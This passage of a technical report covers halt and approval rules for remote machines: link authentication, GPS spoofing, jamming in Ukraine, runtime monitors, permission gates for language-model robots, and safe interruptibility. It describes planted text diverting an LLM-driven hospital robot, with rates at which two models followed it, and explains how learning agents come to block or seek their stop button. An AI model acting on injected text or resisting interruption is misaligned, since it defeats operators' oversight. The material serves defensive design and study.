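To authenticate an approval, the supervisor's station calculates a code from the message and a secret key, and sends the code with the message. The machine repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Unlike the checksums in factory safety protocols, this code cannot be calculated without the key.

An attacker can record an approval and replay it later. An authentication code alone does not prevent this, because the recorded code is still valid. The machine therefore puts a new random number in each request and accepts only an approval that includes that number and arrives before a deadline.

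On an acoustic link that carries 100 bits per second, a 128-bit code adds 1.3 seconds to every message. The deadline has to allow for the slowest legitimate reply, so an attacker who can delay messages may deliver a real approval just before it expires, after the scene has changed. Someone who captures a vehicle may extract its key, which is a good reason to give each vehicle a different one, but a station that loads the wrong key cannot control its own vehicle.

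Forged commands work in practice. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed an officer whose unit poses as the operator of Russian drones and sends them commands. For a time, the unit sent a command to reconnect, and the drone dropped its original connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. The drones presumably did not authenticate the command properly. This is one officer's account, and it includes no count of drones brought down this way.

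Authentication protects a human in the loop much better than a human on the loop. A level 5 system acts only with human approval, so an attacker has to forge an approval to make it act. A level 6 system acts unless somebody objects, so the attacker only has to block the veto, which authentication can't prevent. The halt rule of a level 6 system therefore has to rely on authenticated heartbeats.

### False positions

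An attacker can mislead a machine about its position without interfering with the control link. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, described a test of this to a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in July 2012. A month earlier, with government permission, his team had broadcast false GPS signals to its own small helicopter from about half a mile away. The signals indicated that the hovering helicopter was climbing, so it compensated by descending towards the desert floor.

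A lost-link procedure can make false navigation signals more useful to an attacker. If the attacker blocks the control link, a drone that is meant to fly home will head for wherever its navigation system places home. False signals could send it to another field or into a hill, and the pilot could not intervene.

One defence is to sign the satellite data. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered this free of charge since 24 July 2025, according to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*. A receiver uses a public key to check that the data came from Galileo and that nobody changed it. At startup, the receiver needs a trusted clock accurate to within five minutes. The service does not protect against jamming.

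The signature also covers only part of what a receiver uses. A receiver calculates its distance to a satellite from the signal's arrival time, and Galileo does not yet authenticate that ranging signal. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) lists a service to do so among the next steps. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the current service, when used without other certified systems, to purposes that do not affect human safety, which would exclude guiding a drone home over a town.

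The other defence is to compare the satellite position with an independent estimate from motion sensors or a camera. Motion sensors drift, so the comparison has to tolerate some disagreement. If it tolerates a drift of 0.5 metres per second, a false signal that moves the apparent position at that speed can shift a drone by 900 metres in half an hour without raising an alarm. A tighter limit would catch this but cause more false alarms. Cameras do not drift in the same way, but they work poorly in fog and over open water.

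Humphreys told the subcommittee that there was "no quick, easy, and cheap fix". He recommended requiring non-recreational civil drones heavier than 18 pounds to have navigation that resists false signals.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone, with little visible damage. US officials said it had been on a CIA mission (Martinez, 2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*).

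An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot. The engineer said they then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran, while its navigation system showed it landing at its base in Afghanistan. If this account is true, the lost-link procedure helped Iran capture the aircraft.

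Some evidence fits the account. The drone came down nearly whole, which US officials could not explain at the time. The engineer attributed the damage to its underside to the two landing sites differing in altitude by a few metres. Robert Densmore, a former electronic warfare specialist in the US Navy, told the newspaper that changing a drone's course this way was "certainly possible".

American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News (2011) that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Stephen Trimble, an aviation analyst, thought Iran's jamming equipment could explain the claim, but said the drone might instead have run out of fuel and malfunctioned. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011).

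The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) objects more specifically that the drone's lost-link procedure was to circle until the link returned or the fuel ran out, because wind and traffic make an automatic landing at its base too uncertain. False coordinates alone would not make a circling drone land. Humphreys's test does not settle the question either, because his helicopter used open civil signals, while the US military encrypts its own.

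The cause remains unproven, but the dispute shows why armed forces keep lost-link procedures secret. An enemy who knows where a drone will circle can wait for it there, but air traffic controllers need the same information to keep other aircraft away.

### Flooding the approver

Thieves break into online accounts by triggering login prompts on the victim's phone until the victim approves one by mistake or to make the prompts stop. An enemy could try something similar against a weapon's supervisor by setting out decoys that each trigger a request to attack. There is little public evidence of this tactic being used against weapons, but the San Francisco blackout showed how a surge of requests can overwhelm remote staff even without an attacker.

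ARI, a US group that works on AI policy, argued in April 2026 that rushed supervisors rubber-stamp what a machine proposes. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. This would prevent the fastest approvals but still allow 720 decisions an hour. Five seconds is also much less than the 33 seconds that volunteers with the best display typically took over each request in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

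A limit on requests protects the supervisor's judgement but leaves some genuine requests unanswered. Suppose decoys cause nine false requests a minute, alongside one genuine request, and the supervisor can judge only two a minute properly. If the system picks two at random each minute, four out of five genuine requests get no answer on average. The default on silence then applies to them, so the decoys have the same effect as jamming. Ranking requests by importance helps only if the software can tell decoys from real targets, and software that could do so reliably would not have sent the false requests.

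### Halting or continuing under attack

An attacker who cuts a machine's communications can stop it if it always halts when it loses contact, or leave it running unsupervised if it carries on. ARI similarly argues that the case for letting weapons act alone is strongest where communications fail, which is also where nobody can correct a mistake.

A person can stop a robotaxi without radio equipment. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco did so by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. KQED describes one car that began flashing its lights and then sat still. According to Mission Local, company staff could arrive within about ten minutes to free a car. Fortune (2023) reported that the group accused robotaxis of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, and timed its campaign for the week of a state hearing on expanding the service. The cones triggered a halt through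 the cars' sensors, so a better communication link would not have kept the cars moving.

Other people have since stopped robotaxis in more threatening ways. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger left helpless in a Waymo car during vandalism. In November 2026, police and company officials said a man in Denver had been trapping Waymo cars and throwing eggs at them, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

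Stopping is still the right default when someone stands in front of a car, because a car that pushed through protesters could also push through injured pedestrians. A city can tolerate people blocking cars this way because they stop only one car each time and the police can arrest those who abuse it. An army cannot arrest the enemy's jammer crews, and one jammer can affect every drone in range.

Some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk that his unit jams such a drone until it turns back, then stops jamming so that it comes forward again. By repeating this, the unit can keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel. If the drone needed steady contact and a new order before resuming its mission, it would fly home after the first burst of jamming, so its owner would keep the drone but still lose the mission.

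Mixed rules, such as letting a system finish only what a person has already approved, limit what an adversary can gain. Under that rule, jamming the link before approval stops the system's attack. If the jamming starts after approval, the person can no longer call off the attack, but this affects only the one target already selected.

How long the drone operates without a veto depends on how far away it can lock on to its target. CSIS's March 2025 study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that target recognition range had improved from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. The figures below assume a drone flying at 60 km/h and a bystander walking at 1.5 metres per second.

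| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | How far a bystander can walk |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 18 seconds | 27 m |
| 1 km | 1 minute | 90 m |
| 2 km | 2 minutes | 180 m |

A longer range helps against jammers placed farther from the target, but it gives more people time to walk into danger after the operator loses the veto. An enemy could also move a decoy or a civilian vehicle into the drone's view during those two minutes. A short expiry time reduces both risks, and so does requiring the drone to break off if it loses sight of the target.

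Another mixed rule treats jamming differently from an ordinary loss of signal. If a receiver picks up strong radio noise but no messages, the machine could leave the area or switch to another link. But low-power jamming can look like a weak signal, so the machine should not do anything dangerous if it mistakes one for the other.

### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine still depend on their operators. A strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through video goggles, typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS's mid-2026 analysis *Defining Autonomy*. The analysis describes the communication link between drone and operator as the critical weakness these systems share, because most of them crash or drift off course when jamming or terrain cuts it.

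Electronic warfare has brought down or diverted many drones. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, estimated that Russia lost 45% of its Shahed-type attack drones this way over two months in late 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. This figure is weak evidence about lost control links, because these long-range drones have often flown stored routes by satellite navigation. Jammed or false position signals probably caused many of the losses.

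A link can also fail because its provider switches it off. SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite internet service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that this was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Encryption and frequency changes would not have kept the link working, because the company that ran the network had blocked it.

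Both sides have turned to drones that trail an optical fibre. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024 and says Ukraine copied it within a week. Typical ranges were 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and later reports put them at 40 to 50 km. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, in *20% to 70%*). In November, Russia was expanding its use of fixed-wing, fibre-optic Molniya drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

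The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its switch to fibre-linked drones is strong evidence that heavy jamming does not force an army to give up human approval. A pilot with a fibre link can watch live video and call off the attack until the last moment. But in the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly slowly to keep their cables from catching on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns.

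The other common answer to jamming is onboard guidance for the last stretch. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and selects the target, and software then steers the drone in even if the link fails. CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results, and the figures don't come from a controlled comparison. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand before software guided them over the final stretch.

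Reports of "autonomous" drones often concern navigation, not the choice of targets. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia has fitted Geran drones, its version of the Shahed, with a system that compares the ground below with stored map images. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that jamming over Kyiv stops Shaheds that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still get through. A drone that finds its own way to stored coordinates is hard to jam, but a person has still chosen where it will strike. Both reports rely on Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence technology adviser, so they are not independent.

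| Function | Evidence that forces use it | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Control through an optical fibre | Strong, on both sides | The pilot, with live video |
| Onboard guidance for the last stretch | Strong | The pilot, before the link fails |
| Navigation by stored images | Reported in Russian drones in October 2026 | Probably a planner, before launch |
| Searching for and attacking targets alone | Disputed | The drone, if the reports are right |

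CSIS's 2026 analysis is inconsistent about whether Russia has fielded a fully autonomous drone. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later it urges the United States to hurry because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more cautious and fits better with the paper's account of how many people a typical strike still needs.

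## Enforcing and testing the rules

Designers have to build halt and approval rules into the machine so that a software fault, a misleading instruction or an attacker cannot easily bypass them. Before a real communication link fails, they also need evidence that the rules work.

### Why the rule sits outside the controller

Putting a rule inside the software that steers the machine is simplest, but a single fault there can both cause dangerous behaviour and disable the rule against it. A separate program or circuit that only enforces the rule is less likely to fail together with the controller, and it is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly. The casting robot works this way. Its watchdog stops the motors through the arm's own safety circuit, whatever the motion software has calculated.

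The separation matters more when the controller contains a neural network, because engineers can rarely verify how a network will behave in every situation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing and verification always leave gaps because nobody can anticipate every real-world situation. It recommends limiting what the controller may do while the machine is running, instead of trying to prove the whole controller safe. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a simple trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when the machine is about to break a safety limit.

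The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. ASTM International, a standards body, covers the use of runtime assurance in aircraft in its standard F3269. The design works in four steps:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. The monitor applies a switching condition, which tests whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there.
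4. If the test succeeds, the action goes ahead. If not, a switch gives control to a simple backup controller that engineers have already verified.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. A lost-link rule has the same parts. The monitor is a watchdog, the switching condition is a period of silence, and the backup for a delivery drone is to fly home.

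### Switching early enough

A monitor that waits until the machine reaches a limit acts too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the machine within those limits. A car driving at 60 km/h towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

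Suppose a delivery drone must not cross an airport's boundary. Its backup system brakes at 4 metres per second squared and then hovers. The monitor checks the drone every half second, the motors take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the position estimate may be wrong by 3 metres. The table shows how far from the boundary the monitor has to switch to the backup.

| Allowance | At 20 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
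| Braking distance, v²/2a | 50 m | 12.5 m |
| Travel between two checks | 10 m | 5 m |
| Travel before the motors respond | 6 m | 3 m |
| Position error | 3 m | 3 m |
| Total | 69 m | 23.5 m |

If the designer considered only the braking distance and set the switch at 50 metres, the faster drone could end up 19 metres inside the airport. Even 69 metres is too little if the backup performs worse than expected. For example, if a tailwind reduced braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone could end up as much as 17 metres over the boundary.

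A wider margin would prevent this, but it would also keep the drone out of airspace it could use safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off more generally. Engineers can work out switching conditions in advance, which takes little computing during flight but may make the drone turn back unnecessarily. Other designs check during operation whether a proposed action is safe, and switch to a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

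The backup need not be simple if the system checks its plans during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with such checks. In its case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

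A Simplex design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run correctly. If the complex controller, monitor and backup share one computer and it crashes, the drone loses all three. The designer must also decide when to return control to the complex controller. If it takes over again as soon as the drone is clear of the airport, it may steer the drone straight back to the boundary.

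A drone that loses its link is recoverable only while it has enough battery to reach a landing site. The limit on how long it can hold after losing contact is therefore also a switching condition.

### Permission gates for language models

Some robots and software agents now use a language model to plan their actions. A monitor that checks speed and distance cannot detect whether anyone approved the plan. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that must take medicine to Station 101. Its camera captures a notice saying that the station has closed and packages should go to Station 103. The model changes the destination, and a safety monitor detects no problem because the new route is free of obstacles.

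The proposed remedy is a mission that the operator signs digitally before the robot sets off. It lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any numerical limits, and an expiry time. The language model can propose anything, but the robot acts only if the action passes two separate gates, one that compares it with the signed mission and one that checks physical safety. The signed mission is an advance approval in a form that a machine can check, so an onboard gate could enforce it without a communication link.

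Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate by giving two language models text meant to divert them from their missions.

| Model | Trials | Unauthorised actions proposed | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 120 | 86 | 86 |

The models differed greatly in how often they followed the planted text, but the gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. In a separate test, a safety gate alone let through all 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions. The two gates together blocked all 11 and still allowed seven legitimate actions.

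The gate made one mistake in an early run, when it let a robot return to base. The operator meant to allow this only when the battery was low, but the signed mission did not include that condition. The gate rejected the same action after Chepuri and Srivastava added it. The gate can enforce only the conditions written into the signed mission, and it relies on the robot's estimate of its position, so it may approve an action for Room 101 when the robot is actually in Room 103.

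*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a similar gate for software agents, which can permit each action, deny it, or defer it to wait for a person's approval. The tool that carries out the action accepts only a signed permit for that exact action, so an agent can't bypass the gate by calling the tool directly. In one test, all 10,000 direct calls failed. The gate also denied or deferred all 200 actions when it timed out or somebody triggered its kill switch.

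The median decision took 2.2 milliseconds, so the gate itself would rarely slow an agent down. But Fatmi ran the tests on a single workstation. A gate at the far end of a radio link would add a delay and be unreachable when the link failed. Like other requests for approval, a deferred action needs an expiry time.

Fatmi reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no action can bypass the gate. By the paper's definition of coverage, about seven in 10,000 attempted actions went ahead without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to malformed requests and faults introduced deliberately in the test, but a gate has to block unpermitted actions in those cases too.

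### Actions that need no new approval

Both gates fail closed, meaning they refuse actions when the gate itself malfunctions. This is usually right for a delivery or a payment, but a gate that refuses everything could also block the command to stop. If a robot arm is pressing someone against a wall when its gate crashes, refusing to let the arm release the pressure prolongs the injury.

Chepuri and Srivastava therefore allow designers to approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy covers these actions, so the system can still take them without new approval when the ordinary mission has expired or nobody can renew it.

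The list of actions has to suit the machine, since cutting the motors is harmless for most wheeled hospital robots but not for walking ones. Each action also needs narrow conditions, because an attacker could otherwise keep a robot idle by sending it false warnings. The missing battery condition shows how easily a designer can make such a permission too broad.

If the gate crashes, the robot must not carry out the language model's commands unchecked. Engineers can ensure this by connecting the motors so that ordinary commands can reach them only through the gate, and by adding a watchdog to detect when the gate has stopped.

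### Safe interruptibility

A machine that learns may start preventing people from using its stop button. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that earns reward for its task and occasionally tries random actions, while an operator sometimes presses a button to stop it. If a random action blocks access to the button, the robot works for longer and earns more, so it may learn to block the button regularly.

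In a small simulated world, a robot earned 9,967 points when nobody interrupted it. When a simulated person began pressing the interrupt button after training ended, its total fell to 5,655. A robot that was still learning could therefore gain up to about 4,300 points by disabling the button.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that if shutdown counts as zero reward, a program that expects to lose points does better by getting itself switched off. The same applies to a rule that halts a system when it loses its communication link. A delivery robot that stops in places with poor reception may learn to avoid them, which could be useful. But if its remaining deliveries are likely to lose it points, it may learn to seek those places out.

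In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a standard called safe interruptibility. Roughly, a learning system meets it if interruptions during training do not stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Training then gives it no reason to avoid or seek interruption.

Whether a learner meets the standard depends on how it values its actions. Suppose a robot reaches a junction where its best option is worth 100 points, but an operator makes it take one worth 20. Q-learning values the step leading to the junction by the best option available there, so it still uses 100. A related method, Sarsa, uses the option the robot actually took, so it uses 20, and the robot gradually learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

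Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the learner explores enough. Sarsa and policy-gradient methods are not, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so. The policy-gradient result matters because developers commonly use these methods to train language models.

The result describes what a learner approaches after unlimited experience, so it offers little assurance about a robot halfway through training. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a learner that obeyed every interruption from the start might never experience what it needs to learn. The chance that an interruption takes effect therefore has to rise towards 100% during training. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for the emergency stop on a factory robot.

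How a system records an interruption probably matters too. Riedl and Harrison think a robot that uses Q-learning is at risk of learning to disable the button that interrupts it. If the robot's software records a forced move as the robot's own action, Q-learning can disregard it. If the move looks like something that happens near the button, the robot can learn to prevent it.

Later work has extended the idea to groups of robots, which can learn from each other's interruptions. If operators often stop a forklift in one warehouse aisle, the robot behind it may learn to avoid that aisle. The 2017 study of several learners found conditions that prevent such learned avoidance in robots that take each other's actions into account. Robots that learn independently must also detect interruptions and discard the affected experience.

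Riedl and Harrison propose a different solution, in which pressing the button switches the robot's software to a simulated world where its task appears to continue, while a person can control the real robot. The software loses no reward, so it has no incentive to avoid the button. But the simulation must closely match reality, and if the task is easier there, the robot may learn to seek interruption. They tested the idea only in simple grid worlds. For a physical machine, a stop circuit that the learning software cannot affect is more dependable.

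### A halt rule that testers can check

"The robot stops safely if it loses contact" is too vague to test. A checkable version states that whenever the link has been down for t seconds, the system reaches the safe state within d seconds. More formally, for every moment τ:

if the link is down throughout [τ − t, τ], the system is in the safe state at some moment in [τ, τ + d].

For the casting robot, t is 0.2 seconds and d is 0.3 seconds. The safe state also needs a measurable definition, such as zero arm speed with the motor power off.

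This wording still has gaps. A robot that stopped and immediately started again would satisfy it, so the rule should add that the robot stays in the safe state until an operator restarts it. The rule also has to define "down", because some engineers might count the link as working if the robot can send messages but not receive them. A robot that never moved would also pass every test, so the designer needs a second requirement that limits false stops, for example to one a month.

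The rule for the Shadow, the military surveillance aircraft, has the same form but very different numbers. Its t is 15 seconds, but d is more than an hour because the aircraft may circle for that long before it comes down. A test that only checked the landing would miss many earlier problems, so testers could add intermediate requirements, such as requiring the aircraft to turn towards the holding point within five seconds of the watchdog tripping.

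Approval rules can take a similar form. The underwater vehicle's rule might be that it starts no cut unless it holds an unexpired approval for that particular rope. A single logged cut without such an approval would prove a violation.

### Four ways to test the rule

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking: a computer searches every state of a simplified model | That no sequence of events in the model breaks the rule | Anything the model leaves out, such as a worn brake |
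| Simulation: a computer runs many detailed scenarios | How the system behaves in a wide range of conditions, including dangerous ones | Effects that the simulation gets wrong |
| Fault injection: testers deliberately cause a fault in a simulated or real system | How the system responds to a particular fault at a chosen moment | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Field trials: people use the real system in realistic conditions | How equipment, operators and surroundings work together | Rare events, because trials are slow and expensive |

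A model of the casting robot might record how many heartbeats it has missed (zero to four), which of four modes the arm is in, whether the link works and whether an operator has acknowledged the fault. This gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations, all of which a computer can check almost instantly. The check might show that a heartbeat arriving while the arm is slowing down resets the watchdog and restarts the arm, which a tester who unplugged the antenna a few times could easily miss. But a combined model of 20 such robots would have up to about 10³⁸ combinations, so engineers would have to simplify it or check each robot separately.

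Fault injection is useful when the moment of failure matters. If a delivery drone takes 30 seconds to lower its parcel during a 15-minute flight, only one in 30 random link failures will begin while the line is out. A tester can cut the link at that point and also jam the winch. Testing the six kinds of degraded link in each of five phases of flight requires 30 cases, or 60 if each is run with both a short and a long failure. Testers should also disable the monitor and the backup, since a Simplex design depends on both.

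### How much a clean record proves

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n. This bound also determined how many trials the underwater vehicle needed.

Showing that a halt rule fails less than once in 1,000 link losses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, those trials would take 500 hours. If one trial failed, the tester would need about 4,750 in total to support the same claim. Fixing the fault changes the system, so developers should normally restart the count afterwards.

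Trials alone cannot establish the lowest failure rates. Showing that the factory protocol PROFIsafe meets the limit of one dangerous failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Engineers therefore have to rely mainly on mathematical analysis of the checksums and on data about component failures.

The trials also have to be independent. The 109 rejections by the AuthGuard-R gate would suggest a failure rate below about 2.8%, but many came from repeated runs of the same kinds of attack. If the gate rejects one attack of a given kind, it will probably reject the next.

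The 3/n bound covers only the kinds of failure that the trials sampled. If a tester switches off the drone's radio 3,000 times and the drone flies home every time, the bound is 0.1%. But if 5% of link losses in service affect only the downlink, and the drone never detects those losses, the real failure rate is 5%, or 50 times the bound.

Testing each kind of loss separately would reveal this. If one-way losses make up 5% of the total, about 150 trials without a failure would show that the drone mishandles less than 2% of them, which adds at most 0.1% to the overall failure rate. This calculation depends on knowing how common each kind is. An attacker can choose the kind that the drone handles worst, so its share among accidental losses doesn't matter in an attack.

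### Experiments with degraded links

Experiments that measure how well remote control works on a poor link can help designers decide when a halt rule should take over. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) presents a system for testing remotely controlled driving in simulation and with a full-size research vehicle. The system uses standard Linux tools to delay messages by a chosen amount and records when each image and command is sent and received. In its tests, camera-based lane keeping got worse nonlinearly as the delay grew, so results at 50 ms are a poor guide to performance at 200 ms.

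*TEAR* (2026) tested a simulated robot that a person remotely controlled in a task with oranges. Longer delays mainly made successful attempts slower. Moderate packet loss had little effect, but severe loss reduced the success rate and affected completion times. These times include only successful attempts, so they may understate the problem if the slowest attempts failed.

These results suggest that a halt rule should be based on separate measurements of delay and packet loss. A robot might slow down when delays grow, but stop or switch to its onboard software when it loses too many commands. *TEAR* keeps such software on the robot for periods of poor communication. However, the trials held each fault constant, so they do not show how an operator copes with a link that keeps failing and recovering.

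### Military tests against jamming

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of major weapons. On outdoor ranges, testers use equipment that imitates enemy jammers and radars. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more of this equipment, and more kinds, including jammers for GPS and data links. It also recommends mobile instruments that record the radio signals present during a test. Without these recordings, testers may not be able to tell whether a drone turned back because of jamming or a software fault.

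DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible" and recommends simulations that testers continually check against physical tests. The small number of live trials seriously limits the testing of halt rules, because even twenty jammed flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 14%. But simulations need accurate models of the enemy's equipment, and testers of recent electronic warfare systems for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

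The annual report notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. A survey is a weak test of an approval rule, because an operator who approves everything may feel comfortable. Testers could instead include some requests that the operator should refuse and count how many he or she approves, as Hossain and colleagues did with software agents.

The office now has far fewer people to oversee this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and drop functions the law did not require. He said this would eliminate redundant work and save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The table takes its staffing figures from that article and its budget figures from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The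 oversight list comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |
| Annual budget | $336.1 million (2026) | $112.4 million (requested for 2027) |

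GAO also lists staff posts by department, and these add up to 89 before the cuts, 30 afterwards and 45 in January 2026. Some posts had returned by then, but the total was still about half the lower starting figure of 89. The oversight list is shorter partly because programmes were cancelled or merged, so it does not mean that 92 active weapons lost their oversight.

Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense reports that the office lost expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields. This loss is a particular problem for halt rules because a tester who does not understand jamming may accept a test that only switches off the radio.

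Some weapons may also avoid this oversight. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth about the cuts, citing GAO's finding that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster development path were on the oversight list in February (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Staff worried that the armed forces could use the faster path to avoid some realistic tests.

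The public can also see less of the results. According to the letter, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also reports the removal. These reports were one of the few ways for outsiders to learn how American weapons performed in tests, including tests against jamming.

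## What carries over between factories, roads, airspace and war

A halt rule that has passed thousands of tests in a factory may fail much more often on a drone, because a drone can lose its link far more often. Suppose the rule fails once in every 1,000 link losses. On the casting robot, which has a 200 ms gap about once every 58 days, it would fail roughly once every 160 years. On a drone that loses its link once a day, it would fail about once every three years, and a fleet of 1,000 such drones would have one failure a day.

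### Six conditions

The claim that a rule proven in one setting can be adopted in another rests on six premises:

1. The machine has a safe state and can reach it. This holds best for a fenced robot arm and worst for a one-way attack drone.
2. Halting costs little. A factory loses a few minutes of output, but an army may lose a battle.
3. Link losses are rare and independent of each other. A cabled factory robot comes closest to this, and a drone on a jammed battlefield is furthest from it.
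4. Nobody profits from causing link losses. This is true of most factories and false in war.
5. An approver is available and informed. A factory operator can look through the fence, while the operator of a jammed weapon can neither see nor answer.
6. The rule covers the people it puts at risk, so that its authors had to count harm to them. Factory rules do this best. Rules for weapons do it worst, because armed forces write them mainly to serve their own side.

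| Condition | Factory robots | Road vehicles | Civil aircraft | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable safe state | Usually: brakes on, power off | Depends on the road and the failure | A landing site, while energy lasts | Often none for one-way munitions |
| Cheap halt | Yes | No, in traffic | Sometimes: a lost delivery, or a lost aircraft | No |
| Rare, independent link losses | Nearly, on a cable | Rare for one car, but shared by a fleet | Rare with several links, but shared by a fleet | No |
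| Nobody profits | Usually | Mostly, though vandals gain from stopping cars | Mostly | No |
| Available, informed approver | Yes | On ordinary days | Usually, for one aircraft | Only until jamming starts |
| People at risk covered | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

A one-way munition may have no safe state, because even ditching leaves a live charge on the ground. Road rules mainly cover people near the car, but in the San Francisco blackout, someone waiting for an ambulance several streets away was also at risk. Aviation rules cover people on the ground, but those people cannot see a lost-link route or move out of its way.

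Weapons fail three of the conditions because an enemy with a jammer benefits from link losses, makes them common and cuts off the approver. An army that switches to fibre-optic drones largely removes all three problems without rewriting its approval rule. Changing the operating conditions can therefore be easier than finding a rule that suits them.

### Spacecraft in safe mode

Spacecraft are a good test of these conditions because they operate with long delays and nobody nearby to harm. A spacecraft that detects a fault usually enters safe mode, where it suspends nonessential functions and concentrates on tasks such as communication and power management, according to a NASA (2025) update on its Jupiter probe Juno.

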